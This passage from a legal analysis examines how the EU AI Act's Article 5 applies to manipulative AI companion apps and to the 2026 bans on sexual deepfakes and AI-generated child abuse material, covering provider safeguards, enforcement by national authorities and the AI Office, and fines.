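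Vagueness is another common complaint. *Significant Harm in EU Law*, a paper on voice assistants, warns that leaving "significant harm" undefined gives interpreters more discretion and creates legal uncertainty. The Future of Privacy Forum finds some of the conditions highly subjective. BEUC considers the threshold too high for psychological harm because it tolerates manipulation up to a point. In its summary, BEUC also claims that the threshold often excludes psychological harm, but in the main text it concludes, like the Commission, that the ban covers such harm.

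*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes the status of AI companions under the AI Act as uncertain and considers whether they might be high-risk systems or general-purpose models. A companion app is an AI system, not just a model, so Article 5 can cover it even if it is also high-risk.

BEUC claims that the design of companion apps breaks the ban on manipulation. In tests for its report, researchers spent six weeks posing as three vulnerable users, one each on Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. Character AI and My AI rejected users who gave too young an age, but then let them sign up with the same email address and a new age. When the researchers hinted that they were younger than they had claimed, both apps kept chatting, while Replika asked them to confirm that they were adults. The tests are useful evidence of weak protection for children, but they don't show that any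 app distorted a real person's behaviour or caused harm, because the users were invented.

*AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, has stronger evidence about techniques. It counts 276 dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer users towards choices that benefit the company, across five companion apps. Three of the apps, for example, score the user's "relationship" with a character and unlock more features as the score rises. The lab argues that choosing such designs is enough to show that the companies mean to increase spending, engagement and personal disclosures. If a regulator accepted this as proof of a manipulative objective, it wouldn't also need to prove a manipulative effect. It would still need evidence that significant harm was reasonably likely, and the lab acknowledges that it is hard to confirm how well these designs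 manipulate users or how they affect them.

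## The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes, and who enforces Article 5

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Unlike the older bans, these two include written rules on when a provider is responsible for output it did not intend.

### Where the new bans came from

The EU added the bans through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which was meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. The Commission had proposed changes in 2025 to help businesses, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The deepfake ban seems to have been added later, since the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on the position its members took in March 2026,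 says they wanted "to introduce" it. Parliament approved the final text in June, and it became law in July.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI develops and offers on the social network X, probably played a part in the amendment. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that Grok caused an international outcry earlier in 2026, after people used it to make thousands of nude images of others, including minors. The recitals don't mention Grok, though, and refer only to the spread of "nudification" applications in general. If the scandal did drive the amendment, that counts against the belief in an exemption, because Grok is a general-purpose chatbot and not a dedicated nudification app.

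### What the bans cover

Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The person has to look or sound realistic, but the setting can be absurd. A convincing nude image of a politician on the moon would count, but a crude cartoon wouldn't.

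Under recital 12, the ban on sexual deepfakes excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so an app that puts a colleague in a bikini would seem to fall outside it, even if the result is humiliating. Article 5(1b) also excludes edits to an existing intimate picture, such as brightening it, that don't make it more revealing or change the sexual activity it shows.

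Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as defined in a 2011 EU directive. It applies regardless of consent and even if no real child is involved. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from an international network of reporting hotlines, notes that AI tools can produce such images without starting from a photograph of a child. The ban makes an exception where national law recognises a defence, for instance for police investigations or for testing whether a system complies. Marlow can hardly check its filters without trying to defeat them, so it would need to know whether its country's law protects its testers.

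### When a provider or deployer is responsible

Read alone, point (ba) would be extremely broad, because it covers any "AI system that generates" this material, and many image generators can. Article 5(1a) narrows both bans. A provider breaks them only if:

- producing such material is the system's intended purpose; or
- the system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

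A deployer breaks them only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

The developer of an app that promises to undress anyone in a photo clearly breaks Article 5 by launching it in the EU, because the forbidden output is the app's intended purpose. A filter that protects celebrities wouldn't change that. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote, makes this less clear by saying that providers can't sell such systems "unless they come with adequate technical safeguards". That exception is only for systems with some other purpose. An app for making nude images of consenting adults might be legal, but under recital 12 it should have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person in the picture, and a box where the user ticks "I have permission" would hardly be enough.

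Suppose Marlow adds an image generator to its assistant and advertises it for birthday cards and product photos. Marlow can foresee that some people will upload photos of classmates, so it blocks requests to undress people, scans pictures before showing them, and gives victims a way to report abuse. One user still gets a nude image after hundreds of attempts. Marlow probably hasn't broken the ban, because a result that nobody can repeat isn't clearly "reproducible" and safeguards are acceptable under recital 12 if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. If the user posts a trick online that works for everyone, Marlow has to block it.

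Without those safeguards, Marlow would break Article 5 even if its brochure stayed the same. Anyone could upload a photo, type a sentence and get a nude, and could do so repeatedly. Marlow would have placed a prohibited system on the market, even though it wanted none of these images. Headlines about a ban on "nudification apps" make this easy to miss.

The bank could use the unsafe generator to illustrate its newsletter without breaking the ban, because that isn't a forbidden purpose. Recital 12 also protects a deployer whose system produces a forbidden image by accident. But a photographer who bypassed Marlow's filters to make and sell fake nudes of clients would break the ban, however good the filters were.

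It is less clear how the ban applies to someone who makes such images for private use. The Commission takes the view that the exception for personal use doesn't cover criminal activity, so the answer may depend on whether making the image is a crime in the country where it is made.

If someone retrains an open-source image generator on pornography, that is probably a significant technical modification, and the original provider wouldn't be responsible for the result. Deleting the one line of code that switches on a filter might not count as significant, in which case the provider would need safeguards that are harder to remove. But under Recital 12, what a provider can reasonably correct after release depends on how it released the system.

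### How good the safeguards have to be

The articles don't define "reasonable and adequate", so companies could complain that they can't tell in advance whether their filters are good enough to protect them from the Act's highest fines.

Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Marlow can use these as a checklist, but the recital doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. The standard will also rise as filters improve, so a generator that passes in 2026 could fail later without changing. Article 5(1a) itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, which sounds stricter than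 reducing its likelihood, and a recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it.

In April 2026, before the text was final, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, but asked lawmakers to draft it so that it spared legitimate uses. The legislators did a fair amount to address this. Recital 12 excludes, for example, medical simulations and apps for trying on clothes, provided that they expose no intimate parts or the person has explicitly consented.

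On the day the bans took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how they apply, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The draft is meant to complement the 2025 guidelines on the older bans.

### Whether the amendment confirms the guidelines or reveals a gap

The new test looks a lot like the one in the Commission's 2025 guidelines. This could mean that the legislators agreed with the Commission and wrote its approach into law, but they may instead have had to legislate because the older bans didn't clearly cover systems like Grok.

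There is some evidence for a gap. The legislators refer in recital 11 to an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition". Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told the news agency AFP that EU legislation now "explicitly bans nudifier applications" for the first time, according to Brussels Signal.

I think the gap was in the list of practices, though, and not in the kinds of system that Article 5 covers.

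None of the eight older bans is about sexual images. The ban on manipulation protects people whose behaviour a system distorts, but someone can be the victim of a fake nude without having done anything. Treating unlabelled deepfakes as deception wouldn't cover fake nudes that are labelled as fake. Before the 2026 ban, Article 5 didn't explicitly ban dedicated nudification apps either, but that didn't mean it exempted purpose-built systems.

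The wording doesn't suggest an exemption for general-purpose systems. Recitals 10 to 16, which explain the new bans, never use the term "general-purpose" but repeatedly refer to systems "not intended" to make the banned material. Elsewhere in the regulation, a deadline for marking AI-generated content applies to "AI systems, including general-purpose AI systems", which matches the wording of Article 3(68).

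A lawyer for Marlow would have a better argument about safeguards. Because Article 5(1a) applies only to the two new bans, she could say that the legislators know how to write a safeguard test and chose not to write one for manipulation. But Article 5(1a) mainly limits the new bans. Under it, supplying a system is "only prohibited where" one of its conditions is met, and without it the bans would cover far more general-purpose systems. Parliament's March position likewise banned nudifier systems but exempted those with effective safety measures.

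The amendment supports the Commission's view that Article 5 covers systems with no forbidden purpose, but it gives weaker support to the Commission's exact test for the older bans.

### Who enforces the bans

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5 against most companies. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has exclusive responsibility for two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or a company in the same corporate group, with exceptions that include AI in certain regulated products and in the administration of justice. The second is systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine as defined in EU law.

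Marlow licenses its model from an unrelated lab, so a national authority would supervise its assistant. If the lab launched its own chatbot, the AI Office would supervise that chatbot, even if the two products were almost identical. If the lab then bought Marlow, the AI Office would take over supervision of Marlow's assistant. The bank would stay under national supervision in all these cases, because the AI Office supervises deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same group. The AI Office would probably supervise Grok on both grounds, since xAI develops the model and the chatbot, and X is a very large online platform.

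The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, order access to a system and have the system withdrawn from the market. It can also make a company's promises legally binding and close the case. If a company doesn't comply, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these companies can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will.

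Individuals and organisations can complain too. The European Commission has set up an online complaint tool for systems within the AI Office's remit, and says people can also enforce the bans directly in court.

### What a breach can cost

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, it is €15 million or 3%. A lab with a turnover of €10 billion that wrongly assumed only the rules for models applied to its chatbot would expect a fine of at most €300 million, when it could face up to €700 million under Article 5.

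The fines are another argument against the supposed exemption. Article 75c lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises under Article 99(3), which sets the penalties for breaking Article 5. Those companies include providers of chatbots built on their own general-purpose models, and Article 75c doesn't exclude them.

Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two figures. If Marlow were a small company with a turnover of €20 million, it could be fined at most €1.4 million. Companies in the next size category, which EU law calls small mid-caps, don't get this lower limit under Article 5, so one with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined the full €35 million.

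### The enforcement record so far

The Future of Privacy Forum found no announced enforcement of Article 5 about a year after the first bans began to apply, and no authority appears to have announced a fine or a finding of breach since. This is weak evidence that general-purpose AI is exempt, because there don't seem to be any announced cases against purpose-built systems either. The European Commission's own enforcement began only in August 2026, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*.

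Regulators have been more active under other laws. On 2 December the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. It did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so these aren't Article 5 cases. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* mentions formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images by the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators. Those investigations began before the new bans applied, and the British regulators don't enforce EU law.

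A day after the bans took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the bans, but some countries may not be ready to enforce them for a while. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the bans, The Brussels Times reported.
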